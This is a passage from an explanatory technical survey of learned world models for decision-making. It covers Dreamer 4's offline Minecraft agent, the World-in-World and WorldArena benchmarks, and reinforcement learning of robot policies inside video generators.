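Hansen and Wang used the first signal to decide which new data to collect. For ten unfamiliar tasks, a planner looked for actions that would lead to a high warning signal and carried them out in the real simulator, 50 episodes per task. After further training on these data, the model supported better planning:

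| Data for the ten new tasks | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policies | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

A random policy scored 0.118. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be noise. Still, targeted collection scored within about 10% of expert data, while adding data from random actions seems to have made the model less useful than adding none. The scores measure decision-time planning in simulators, and Hansen and Wang did not test whether a policy trained inside the improved model would exploit it less.

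When new recordings are too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may be able to correct a model by judging its output. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows a judge two imagined trajectories and asks which is more realistic. Training then makes the preferred one more likely under the model. The question has to be about realism, because a judge asked which trajectory does the task better might choose one that reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

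In RENEW, most questions to the judge concern situations where the members of an ensemble make different predictions. With 1,600 judgements, this raised the share of correct predictions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were about randomly chosen situations. In 20-by-20 mazes, it raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%. The judge was a program that knew the true dynamics, whereas human judges would make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but not the real return of a policy trained in it.

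Judgements carry much less information than recordings. Without a pretrained model, the method needed around a million judgements to match what a model learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. The method is also best suited to errors visible in a short clip. A person would easily notice a fireball that vanishes in mid-air, but a monster that never fires looks normal in a short clip because a real monster might not fire in that time either.

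## Dreamer 4: training a Minecraft agent from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 is a video generator that, like Genie 3, renders a world one frame at a time in response to input. In Dreamer 4, however, the input can come from a policy, which improves by reinforcement learning on the generated frames. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* how they trained it for Minecraft without letting the agent play the game until its final test. The agent learned only from 2,541 hours of play that contractors had recorded for OpenAI's VPT project. The recordings contain video at 20 frames a second, the players' mouse and keyboard inputs, and a log of events such as crafting a tool.

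DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds by playing a simplified version of Minecraft for about 1,400 hours. That much trial and error is often too slow and risky for a robot, so Dreamer 4 learns from a fixed set of recordings instead.

Training has three phases. First, a video model learns to predict the recordings. The researchers then add action outputs, trained to imitate the players, and reward outputs, trained to recognise success. Finally, they freeze the video model and improve the policy by reinforcement learning inside it.

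### A video model fast enough to practise in

The video model has two parts. One is a tokenizer with 400 million parameters, which compresses each 640-by-360 frame into 8,192 numbers, about 1/84 as many as the frame's original colour values. During training, it has to restore the whole image from an input with a random share (up to 90%) missing. According to Hafner and colleagues, this made the finished model's videos more spatially consistent. The tokenizer uses only present and past frames, so it can decode video frame by frame during a game.

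The dynamics model, a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters, predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Like Sora, it starts from noise and removes the noise in steps. If $z$ is the clean compressed frame and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the partly noisy version is

$$z^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau z$$

where the signal level $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean).

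An ordinary model of this kind takes 64 denoising steps per frame, which limits it to 0.8 frames a second on one H100 graphics processor, while Minecraft runs at 20. *Shortcut forcing* reduces the number of steps to four. The network receives the step size as an extra input and is trained to reach in one large step the point it would have reached in two steps of half the size. The training target for a step of 1/2 therefore comes from two steps of 1/4, the target for a step of 1/4 comes from two steps of 1/8, and so on down to the smallest steps, which are trained directly on the recordings. Training also gives every frame in a sequence its own noise level, so the model learns to predict from imperfect earlier frames.

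Earlier shortcut models predict a velocity, $z - \epsilon$, which points from the noise to the clean frame. Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame itself, $\hat z$, and calculates the velocity as $(\hat z - z^\tau)/(1-\tau)$. The last of the four steps, from $\tau = 0.75$ to 1, shows why this could matter. Adding a quarter of the calculated velocity to $z^{0.75}$ gives exactly $\hat z$, so the finished frame is the network's prediction of the clean frame. A network that predicts velocities has to cancel the remaining noise precisely, and any noise left in the frame affects the next prediction. Hafner and colleagues suspect that such small errors accumulate in long videos.

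As a further precaution, Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the past frames it reads during generation, which makes small flaws in them matter less. (The paper gives a signal level of 0.1, which by its own definition would be almost pure noise. It presumably means 10% noise.)

The researchers built the model up one change at a time. They trained each version for 48 hours, then let a fixed policy play in it to produce 1,024 videos of about 20 seconds each. The table gives each version's generation speed and Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), for which lower is better. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

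| Change | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 64 denoising steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| Only 4 steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predict clean frames | 9.1 | 326 |
| Measure the error on clean frames | 9.1 | 151 |
| Give more weight to less noisy frames | 9.1 | 102 |
| Mix short and long training sequences | 9.1 | 80 |
| Compare frames across time in every fourth layer only | 18.9 | 70 |
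| Three smaller changes to the transformer | 28.9 | 91 |
| Four times as many tokens per frame | 21.4 | 57 |

Predicting clean frames barely improved results until the loss also measured error on clean frames instead of velocities. At a signal level of 0.75, the same mistake produces a squared error 16 times as large when measured on velocities, so the old loss put much more weight on the last denoising steps.

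Some of the later gains probably come from extra training. An update took 9.8 seconds in the first version and 1.7 in the last, so the last version fitted in nearly six times as many updates in the same time. The FVD scores also compare clips of only 16 frames, less than a second of play, and FVD can miss reversed controls, as the earlier driving example showed.

### Adding a policy without making the model optimistic

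In the second phase, the researchers give the transformer extra inputs, called agent tokens, that specify the current task. Small networks use these tokens to produce the policy's next action and predict the reward. There are 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and the agent earns a reward only when it completes the current task. The policy learns by behavioural cloning, which trains it to imitate the players' actions.

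Most of the recorded play is unrelated to any given task, so half of the training sequences show a player accomplishing one of the 20 tasks. The other half are sampled uniformly from all the recordings. Cloning uses only the successful sequences, and the dynamics model uses only the uniform sample.

The separation keeps the model from becoming too optimistic. Suppose players try something difficult and succeed in 10% of the uniform sequences but in all of the selected ones. If a dynamics model were trained on both halves, 55% of the attempts in its data would succeed, and a policy practising in it would learn that poor attempts usually work.

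The task could distort the dynamics model's predictions in the same way as the Sora caption that mentioned a scored basket. If the model received the task of mining a diamond as input, it could learn to make diamonds appear. To prevent this, the agent tokens can attend to the frames and actions, but no other part of the transformer can attend to them, so the task can change the imagined future only through the actions the policy chooses.

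### Reinforcement learning in the frozen model

Imagined rollouts start from recorded situations, and the reward head scores each generated frame. A new value head serves as the critic, and Dreamer 4 computes lambda-returns as DreamerV3 does. This phase updates only the policy and value heads. Training the whole transformer as well improved results slightly but required more computation.

The policy objective, called PMPO, uses only the sign of the advantage. Let $D^+$ be the imagined states with an advantage of zero or more, $D^-$ those with a negative advantage, and $N$ the total number. The policy $\pi$ minimises

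$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+}\ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{i \in D^-}\ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot \mid s_i)\big]$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The first term makes better-than-expected actions more likely, and the second makes worse-than-expected ones less likely. Because each term is an average over its own set, rare successes keep their influence. If 10 of 1,000 imagined states have a positive advantage, each of them gets 99 times the weight of a negative one.

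Using only the sign gives tasks with large and small returns equal weight without DreamerV3's rescaling. It also means that a mistakenly enormous imagined reward for one step reinforces that action no more strongly than a modest one would. But a small reward error still has its full effect if it changes the sign, as the faulty heating reward did in the thermostat example.

The last term is a penalty for leaving the cloned policy, $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, which the researchers keep as a frozen copy. The direction of the divergence makes the penalty larger for taking up rare actions than for dropping common ones. With two possible actions, raising one from 1% under the cloned policy to 50% adds a penalty of 1.61 nats, while dropping an action that the cloned policy takes half the time adds only 0.69. The policy can therefore give up the players' bad habits with a fairly small penalty, but it gets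 a large one for doing things that players hardly ever did. The world model also has the least data on those situations.

Pessimistic offline methods such as MOPO penalise uncertainty in the model, while Dreamer 4 penalises unfamiliar behaviour directly. A strong enough penalty of either kind would keep the thermostat from finding its best rule. This is less of a problem in Minecraft, because the contractors played in many different ways and the policy can move towards the ones that work.

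Hafner and colleagues did not publish runs with each of these protections removed, so their individual contributions are unknown.

### Seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes

For the test, the agent played 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. It saw only the screen and had to craft items through the game's menus with a mouse and keyboard. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of the episodes, after 20.7 minutes on average. Hafner and colleagues describe it as the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline data.

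The comparison between agents is more informative. The agents include one trained from scratch by cloning; Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, fine-tuned to play by cloning; and Dreamer 4 after the second phase, before any practice in imagination. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning with Gemma 3 | Cloning with the world model | Full Dreamer 4 |
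|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of practice in imagination, because both agents have the same world model and the same recordings. Practice raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, far more than chance would produce in 1,000 episodes. In successful episodes, it also cut the time to get an iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3, and a stone pickaxe from 8.9 to 6.7.

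Almost all of the gain in success rates comes late in the task. The two agents are equally good at getting a stone pickaxe, but of the episodes that reached iron ore, the cloned agent went on to make an ingot in 44% and the agent trained in imagination did so in 59%. The early steps left little room for improvement, while for the later steps there are presumably fewer recordings and the players' habits are less reliable.

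The diamond results are weaker evidence that training in imagination helped. Only the full agent found any diamonds, seven in 1,000 episodes. If it and the cloned agent were equally good, the full agent would find all seven about once in 128 tries, so training in imagination probably helped here too. The full agent's success rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.4%. Running 1,000 episodes averages out luck within the game but not differences between training runs.

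Learning to predict video helped the agent even before it trained in imagination. Behavioural cloning from scratch yielded an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, compared with 16.9% for cloning on top of the world model. Training in imagination then raised the rate to 29.0%, a smaller gain. This fits the Atari results, where an agent that only learned to predict its own representations did very well. Cloning on top of the world model also beat Gemma 3, which had been pretrained on much more data. So a good part of Dreamer 4's success comes from the representations its world model learned, and a smaller but clear part comes from training the policy in imagination.

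The agent also had help with planning. During the test, it received its tasks from a fixed list of 25 entries, which began with mining 10 logs, crafting 20 planks and crafting a table, and led up to the diamond. The researchers wrote this list and left the automatic discovery of such intermediate goals to future work. Cloning on the same world model produced a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of episodes with task inputs and 38.4% without them. For an iron pickaxe, the rates were 16.9% and 0.1%.

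This complicates the comparison with VPT, which Hafner and colleagues say they outperformed with 100 times less data. VPT's cloned policy, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos with inferred actions, never made a wooden pickaxe in this test, but it received no task inputs. A fairer comparison is between VPT and the task-free agent built on Dreamer 4's world model. That agent still does much better than VPT, making a wooden pickaxe in 77.3% of episodes, though it doesn't get nearly as far as the full system.

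### People at the controls

In a second test, a person took the policy's place and used a mouse and keyboard to attempt assigned tasks inside the world model, each from a starting image. The 16 tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The researchers ran the same test on earlier learned versions of Minecraft, except for MineWorld, which was too slow to play. The speeds are for one H100, and the large Oasis model's speed is an estimate.

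| Model | Frames per second | Context | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | 2 | 0.8 s | – |
| Lucid-v1 | 44 | 1.0 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 20 | 1.6 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | about 5 | 1.6 s | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 21 | 9.6 s | 14 of 16 |

The large Oasis model could simulate opening a door or placing a torch. But when the player began to build, it soon filled in large structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to poor modeling of the game's mechanics. The model also seems to predict what players usually do next rather than the effects of their actions, since players who have placed a few blocks usually go on to place more. A policy trained to build walls in such a model could learn to place three blocks and wait for the model to finish the wall.

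This test is much better evidence than FVD that the controls work, because the player chose the actions instead of following a recording. But the developers picked the tasks, and a person trying to build a wall behaves sensibly, while reinforcement learning may produce odd behaviour that earns reward only in the model. The Doom controller that made fireballs vanish exploited a flaw that few human players would have looked for.

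The model has two known flaws that affect longer play. Its context covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, so things the player last saw before that, such as a furnace, may be missing or somewhere else when the player returns. Items in the inventory are also sometimes unclear or change over time, which is a serious problem for practising crafting because the right action depends on exactly what the player is carrying.

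### How many action labels the model needs

Most gameplay videos come without a record of the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only some of those hours. For the rest, the model received a learned placeholder for the unknown actions. Unlike VPT, this approach does not predict the missing actions.

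They then compared 16-frame predictions with held-out recordings, using the image scores PSNR and SSIM. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

| Training actions | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only, tested on the Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

One hundred hours is about 4% of the recordings. The last row comes from a separate experiment on the game's three dimensions. The Overworld has forests, deserts and oceans, the Nether has lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow ground and black towers. The model trained on video of all three, but with actions only for the Overworld. It still learned most of what the actions do in the other two. Video of the other dimensions was necessary, because a model trained on the Overworld alone generated poor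 videos of the Nether.

These results support the case for pretraining on ordinary video and learning the controls from a small labelled set. But the scores cover only 0.8 seconds of play and average over whole images. Crafting the wrong item changes far fewer pixels than turning the camera, so a model could score well without having learned the rarer controls. All three dimensions also share the same physics and keys, so they are much more alike than YouTube videos and a robot arm. The agent that found diamonds practised in a model trained with all the action labels, so how well a policy would learn in the 100-hour version is an open question.

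The researchers also trained the world model on 180 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including both failures and successes. People could steer the imagined arm to pick up objects or flip a bowl. The experiment involved no policy, so it shows that the model can work as a controllable simulator of a real robot, but not yet that a policy can be trained in it.

### The data loop stays open

Dreamer 4 closes the acting and learning loops but not the data loop. The finished agent played 1,000 episodes in the real game for evaluation, and none of them were used for training. If the policy had learned a trick that works only in the world model, there would have been no new recordings to correct the model.

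The rise in iron pickaxes is good evidence that what the policy learned from practice is mostly true of the real game. To estimate how much of the practice was wasted, we would need to compare the success rate inside the model with the real one, as in the Doom experiment, but Hafner and colleagues report only the real one. They write on the project page that the reward model accurately identifies success in imagined scenes, but the evidence there is a set of sample clips.

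Gao and colleagues argue that offline policy improvement should be combined with carefully chosen rollout lengths, caution about uncertain predictions, new real-world data and independent physical tests. Dreamer 4 uses a form of caution and an independent test, but no new data. The Dreamer 4 paper lists "small amounts of corrective online data" among the promising next steps.

Work by Hansen and Wang suggests that adding such data requires retraining the tokenizer as well as the dynamics model. In their experiment with ten unfamiliar tasks, further training on random play with the tokenizer frozen left the model's predictions about 11 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. When they retrained the tokenizer too, the predictions were 2.7 decibels better than that baseline. A dynamics model can't learn much about a new scene if the tokenizer garbles it. In Minecraft, new recordings would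 look much like the old ones, so retraining the tokenizer should matter less there than for a robot in a new building.

### Reproductions and successors

Independent checks have so far focused on the video model. According to *Building World Model from Scratch*, a blog post by someone who reimplemented the model, the original code was not released. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes the most ambitious reproduction, which Diego Martì Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu published in July 2026. The reproduction includes the tokenizer, the dynamics model and the training recipe for Minecraft, but the cloning and reinforcement learning were still to come at that time, so it can't confirm the gain from training in imagination.

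Its creators made one different choice. Their network predicts clean frames, but they measure the error on velocities, and they found this much more stable than predicting velocities. In Hafner and colleagues' design table, the same combination barely improved the videos. The two findings are compatible because training can become more stable without the final videos improving much, but the best form of the loss may depend on the rest of the setup.

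Smaller reproductions cover other parts. *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch* (Hansen, 2026) provides a trained tokenizer and dynamics model for 30 tasks. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* includes every phase, ending with PMPO training in imagination, but its agent is trained for a single toy task, catching a ball in a cup. Fully reproducing the diamond result would need far more computing power. The original models were trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, while each DreamerV3 run in Minecraft fitted on one graphics processor.

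Researchers have applied Dreamer 4's recipe to other kinds of generator. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses it for the Atari game Boxing. It trains reward and termination predictors on frozen world-model features, and its policy starts from cloned behaviour before practising in imagination. In Minecraft, Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) addresses a different limitation, Dreamer 4's fixed set of 20 tasks. Its agent learns from internet-scale video and pursues goals it first receives at test time.

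Two of Dreamer 4's creators, Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, have since left Google DeepMind and founded Embo, a robotics company (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*). The company plans to pretrain one model on internet video, fine-tune it on experience from its own humanoid robots, and let it practise motor skills in imagined scenarios (Embo, 2026). The robots could supply the new recordings that Dreamer 4 lacked, but Embo's November 2026 announcement contained no experimental results.

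## World-in-World: video generators judged by task success

Dreamer 4's video generator comes with a policy, a reward head and a critic. Most video generators have none of these, but an agent can still use them for decision-time planning by generating a video of each plan it is considering. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps. It connects eleven image and video generators to agents in simulated homes and to a simulated robot arm, and compares success rates with and without a generator. No policy is trained during these tests.

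### One decision, step by step

In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph and has to find the spot in an unfamiliar home where it was taken. Its planner is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters. For each decision, the planner writes three scripts of up to five actions each, such as moving forward 20 centimetres or turning 22.5 degrees. An interface translates each script into the input the generator accepts, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or a list of action codes, and the generator produces a video for each script. The planner then compares the videos with the photograph and picks a script. The agent carries out the script's first three actions, looks at its new surroundings and starts again.

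In symbols, the agent picks script number

$$m^\star = \arg\max_m\, S\big(\hat A^{(m)}, \hat O^{(m)} \mid o_t, g\big)$$

where $\hat A^{(m)}$ is a script, $\hat O^{(m)}$ its video, $o_t$ the current view and $g$ the goal. PlaNet also planned by simulating action sequences, but it scored them by adding up predicted rewards. A video generator predicts no rewards, so here the score $S$ is the vision-language model's judgement.

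The agent, like the thermostat that planned two hours ahead, is closed-loop as a whole, although each script is open-loop. It replans after every three actions from a real observation, meaning one computed by a conventional simulator. But if a wall appears in a generated video, the remaining actions in that script stay the same. This explains why Zhang and colleagues call their benchmark closed-loop, while *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it under "open-loop planning".

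### Results on four tasks

The other three tasks work in largely the same way. In active recognition, the agent has to name an object that is mostly hidden or visible only from an extreme angle, and it can make up to ten moves to get a better view. In question answering, the agent explores a home to answer a question about it, and a language model grades the answer. In manipulation, a robot arm presses buttons, slides a block, puts a square piece on a peg or stacks cups.

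The table gives the success rates in the main comparison, except for question answering, which has a score from 0 to 100.

| Task | What proposes the plans | No generator | Best generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Vision-language model | 50.27% | 64.79% |
| Recognition | Simple rules | 39.02% | 62.98% |
| Image-goal navigation | Vision-language model | 35.42% | 46.53% |
| Image-goal navigation | Simple rules | 2.08% | 22.92% |
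| Question answering | Vision-language model | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Manipulation | Vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Manipulation | Diffusion policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

With the vision-language model, the recognition gain is 80 more successes in 551 episodes, far more than chance would produce. The agent also needed fewer moves, 4.06 on average instead of 6.24. But not all of the recognition gain comes from better planning. The agent also uses the generated views as evidence when it names the object, so a generator that can draw the hidden half of a chair helps even if the agent never moves.

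Navigation is a cleaner test because the videos there only affect where the agent goes. The best generator led to 16 more successes in 144 episodes than using no generator. That result alone would be borderline evidence, especially since it was the best of many, but all 16 versions tested with this planner did at least slightly better than no generator.

In manipulation with the vision-language model, the gain is four successes in 200 episodes, which could easily be luck. The five generators used without further training scored 44.0% or 44.5%, so they did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between a gripper and an object is much harder to predict than how a room looks from another angle.

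### How much depends on the base policy

Adding a generator nearly doubled the diffusion policy's success rate on the same four manipulation tasks. This policy was trained on 120 demonstrations per task. Zhang and colleagues had removed its text input so that it would propose more varied movements, so it had no information about, for example, which colour of target to push the block to. The vision-language model that judges the videos presumably did have the instructions. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the instructions available to the agent again, though the judge still needed the videos to identify which movement fitted them.

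The vision-language planner received the exact coordinates of the objects, so a picture of the outcome gave it less new information. It scored 44.5% without a generator, about the same as the diffusion policy with one.

The agent compares five scripts at each manipulation decision. If an episode took only one decision, and each script independently had a 44.5% chance of success, a perfect judge would find a working script 95% of the time. The actual success rate was 46.5%, which suggests that either the planner's scripts tend to share the same flaw or the judge can't tell from the videos which of them would work.

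A generator also can't make up for a lack of good plans to choose from. The rule-based navigator proposes moves roughly at random, and even with a generator it found the goal less often than the vision-language model did without one. The navigator's improvement from 2.08% to 22.92% includes the benefit of adding a vision-language model as judge. Zhang and colleagues did not report the obvious control, in which the same judge picks from the same scripts without seeing any videos.

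World-in-World also tested a second vision-language model, InternVL3, using the same model to propose and judge throughout. With a version of Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), a small open generator, InternVL3's navigation success rose from 13.19% to 40.97%, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 35.42% to 43.05%. This is better evidence that weak planners gain more from a generator, because nothing else about the agent changed. On question answering, InternVL3's score barely changed, from 47.28 to 47.13, but the agent travelled 18% less.

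### Control against visual quality

Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability, meaning how faithfully a generator follows the commanded actions, matters more than visual quality. Given a script of only forward moves, some of the generators they tested drifted off course or invented new scenery, which misleads a planner however sharp the picture is. On the recognition task, success rates rose with controllability scores, while generators with high visual scores did not necessarily do well. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of benchmarks.

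The contrast between visual quality and controllability is less sharp than it sounds because of how Zhang and colleagues measured them. Their visual quality score averages the outputs of two networks that predict how much people would like an image. Their controllability score is 1 minus LPIPS, the feature-based image comparison described earlier, between the generated view and the view the agent would really get after the same actions. This score falls if the generated view leaves out a turn, but also if it shows the turn correctly with the wrong furniture. The result is therefore better described as showing that the accuracy of the generated view matters more than its attractiveness.

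The best recognition score, 64.79%, also fits the claim poorly. It came from Runway Gen-4, a proprietary generator that takes text instructions and was not further trained on the agent's actions. The best action-trained generator scored 62.61% with the same planner. The difference is only 12 episodes in 551, so Gen-4 may not be better, but precise action inputs were evidently not necessary to do well. One possible explanation is that Gen-4 learned more about what partly hidden objects look like, which helps with naming them. Navigation would have been a better test, but Zhang and colleagues report no navigation result for Gen-4.

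### Action data or a better generator

Zhang and colleagues also gave several generators extra training, called post-training, on clips from simulated homes with the actions recorded. None of these homes were used in the tests. The main experiments used about 40,000 clips, and training on them took 5 to 74 hours on one H100 graphics processor, depending on the model.

Post-training improved most generators, but it changed two things at once. The original video generators see only what is in front of the agent, while most of the post-trained ones receive a full panorama. A separate experiment with front-view versions makes it possible to separate the two. These are the navigation success rates with Qwen2.5-VL:

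| Generator | As released | Post-trained, front view | Post-trained, panorama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 40.3% | 38.2% | 43.1% |
| Wan2.1 | 38.2% | 48.6% | 45.1% |
| Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 38.9% | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 36.8% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

With the view held constant, three of the four generators improved, and Wan2.1 improved a lot. SVD did slightly worse, so its gain in the main comparison may come from the panorama rather than from learning the actions. Each figure is based on 144 episodes, so differences of two or three points mean little.

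The claim that action data help more than a better pretrained generator rests mainly on two versions of Wan. Wan2.2 is larger and was pretrained on far more web video than Wan2.1, but after post-training on 40,000 clips both reached about 62.5% accuracy in recognising objects. Other results from the same experiment count against the claim, because a large generator with very little action data did nearly as well as a small one with plenty. Wan2.1, with 14 billion parameters, reached 60.25% after only 400 clips, while SVD, with 1.5 billion, rose from 56.80% to 60.98% after many thousands.

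The two kinds of improvement probably complement each other. This would fit the Dreamer 4 experiments, in which a model trained on a lot of video needed action labels for only a small part of it.

### More simulations

The number of simulated futures also affects success. With post-trained SVD, recognition rose from 53.36% to 60.98% as the average number of generated videos per episode rose from 3 to 11. An agent normally compares two scripts per decision and makes about five decisions per episode, so 11 videos is close to ordinary use, while with 3 the agent must make many of its decisions without comparing any scripts. The experiment shows that regular use of the generator is better than occasional use, but not what would happen with 50 scripts per decision.

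More scripts could eventually do harm. If all the scripts are equally good and the judge's scores contain random errors, the winning script is likely to be one that the judge overrated. On average, its score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two scripts, 1.16 with five and 2.5 with a hundred. This is a mild form of model exploitation, and using only two to five scripts limits it.

Generating videos also slows planning. In a similar set-up, Jin and colleagues measured 3.5 to 21 seconds per round, a delay that a policy trained in advance would avoid.

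### WorldArena and other benchmarks

Benchmarks that measure task success are still unusual. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) lists 34 benchmarks that score a world model's predictions directly, and all of them are open-loop.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined both approaches. It gave 14 models an overall video score based on 16 measures, then tested some of them in three practical roles with a simulated two-armed robot.

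When used as planners, the models worked in the opposite order from those in World-in-World. Each model first generated a video of the task being done, and a second network, an inverse dynamics model, then inferred which actions would produce it. None of the six models tested succeeded in more than 35% of attempts on either of two tasks. π0.5, a ready-made robot policy trained on real data from the same simulator, succeeded in 77% and 66%.

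The overall video score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, but only 0.360 with success at planning. The second correlation is based on six planners, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship. People often cite such figures as proof that visual quality doesn't carry over to control, but the low success rates are stronger evidence of this.

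The inverse dynamics model could also cause poor planning. In the follow-up benchmark, Jin and colleagues tested this by giving an action network the true future frames instead of generated ones. It adjusted a bottle successfully in 66% of attempts, compared with 32% with no future frames and 33% with the frames in the wrong order, so accurate predictions would help a great deal. With generated frames, none of the six models in their main comparison got above 12% on this task. If the set-ups are similar enough to compare, the network did worse with generated frames than with no future frames.

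Other benchmarks test the same link between video and action. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), RoboWM-Bench extracts actions from generated videos and checks whether they work when a robot carries them out. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) describes a test of whether generated videos can fool an inverse dynamics model trained only on real recordings.

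The second role WorldArena tested was policy evaluation. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of π0.5 on different amounts of data and ran them inside two action-conditioned models. Ctrl-World ranked the versions much as the simulator did, while Cosmos-Predict 2.5's ranking matched less closely. Both models overestimated the success rates, perhaps because they were trained too heavily on successful recordings. These overestimates could mislead anyone who needs to know whether a policy is safe to use.

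In the third role, the models generated training data for π0.5 to imitate. On one task, data from two of the six models gave slightly better results than real data (71% and 68%, compared with 66%). On the other task, data from the best model gave 45%, compared with 77% for real data.

### What visual scores are still good for

Visual scores are still useful, and in their June 2026 position paper, Yu and colleagues recommend keeping them as diagnostics. The scores take little compute, reveal obvious failures such as frozen or garbled frames, and help filter generated training data. They can also help determine whether a low success rate is due to the generator, the planner or the judge.

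Yu and colleagues suggest that if a leaderboard needs a single number, a model should first have to pass separate tests of how it responds to actions, whether it predicts success correctly and whether it ranks policies in the right order, so that good visual scores can't make up for failures of control. They also suggest that anyone who uses visual scores as a proxy for usefulness should first check that the two correlate.

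World-in-World supplies some of that evidence. The score that tracked recognition success was itself an image comparison, so the useful distinction may be whether a score takes the commanded actions into account. A visual score that does so needs the true outcome of each script, which is easy to get in a simulator but hard to get on a real robot.

### Why success at planning is weak evidence for training

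Yu and colleagues put planning and policy training on the same top level of their scale because both show whether a model improves decisions. But training requires more of the model, so a generator could do well on World-in-World and still work poorly for training a policy.

A planner in World-in-World tests only a few action sequences at a time in the video generator, and the component that proposes them has not been trained to find the generator's errors. The planner observes its actual surroundings again after a few actions, so a hallucinated doorway leads to only one bad decision. A policy trained inside the generator may encounter the same doorway thousands of times and learn to head for it. Such a policy must also react to generated frames as they appear, whereas the planner's action sequences are fixed in advance. Training also requires a reward signal that stays reliable under sustained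 optimisation, while the judge in World-in-World makes only a few comparisons.

A simulator that gives poor results in planning could still be good for training a policy. If all five candidate plans for stacking cups are bad, even a perfect simulator can't help the planner pick a good one, but a policy could still learn in that simulator by trial and error.

A more direct test would measure what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap:

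$$\text{gap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is a policy optimised inside the model, $\hat J$ is its return in the model, and $J$ is its return in the real environment. For the learned Doom game, the gap $\hat J - J$ was 1,893 steps at the lowest temperature and −174 steps at the best one. Yu and colleagues found essentially no reports of this gap among roughly forty recent papers on world models for decision-making.

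Jin and colleagues did test training itself. They took a version of π0.5 trained to imitate expert demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning inside seven video models. With a learned reward, the best model raised success at ringing a bell from 43.75% to 75.00%, and at adjusting a bottle from 55.08% to 70.70%. Training in the ordinary simulator, with its true reward, raised these rates to 87.30% and 78.90%. The best video models thus produced about two thirds to three quarters of the simulator's improvement.

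These figures somewhat overstate the policies' performance, because Jin and colleagues trained each policy once and reported its best result on the test episodes, which favours lucky points in training. They measured success in the simulator, so a policy that had only learned to exploit flaws in its video model would not have scored well. But they did not report how successful the policies appeared inside the video models, and they acknowledge that some may have exploited the learned rewards during training.

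## World-VLA-Loop and RISE: improving robot policies inside video models

Jin and colleagues tested their policies only in a simulator. In February 2026, two other groups tried the same approach on physical robots. Both began with a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. Developers usually build these policies by fine-tuning a vision-language model on recordings of people operating robots remotely.

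A policy trained on recorded demonstrations imitates competent behaviour, but the recordings rarely show how to recover from a small mistake. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery because the policy makes its own mistakes and learns from the results. But practising on real robots is expensive, so World-VLA-Loop and RISE move the practice into a video model.

### World-VLA-Loop: learning from near misses

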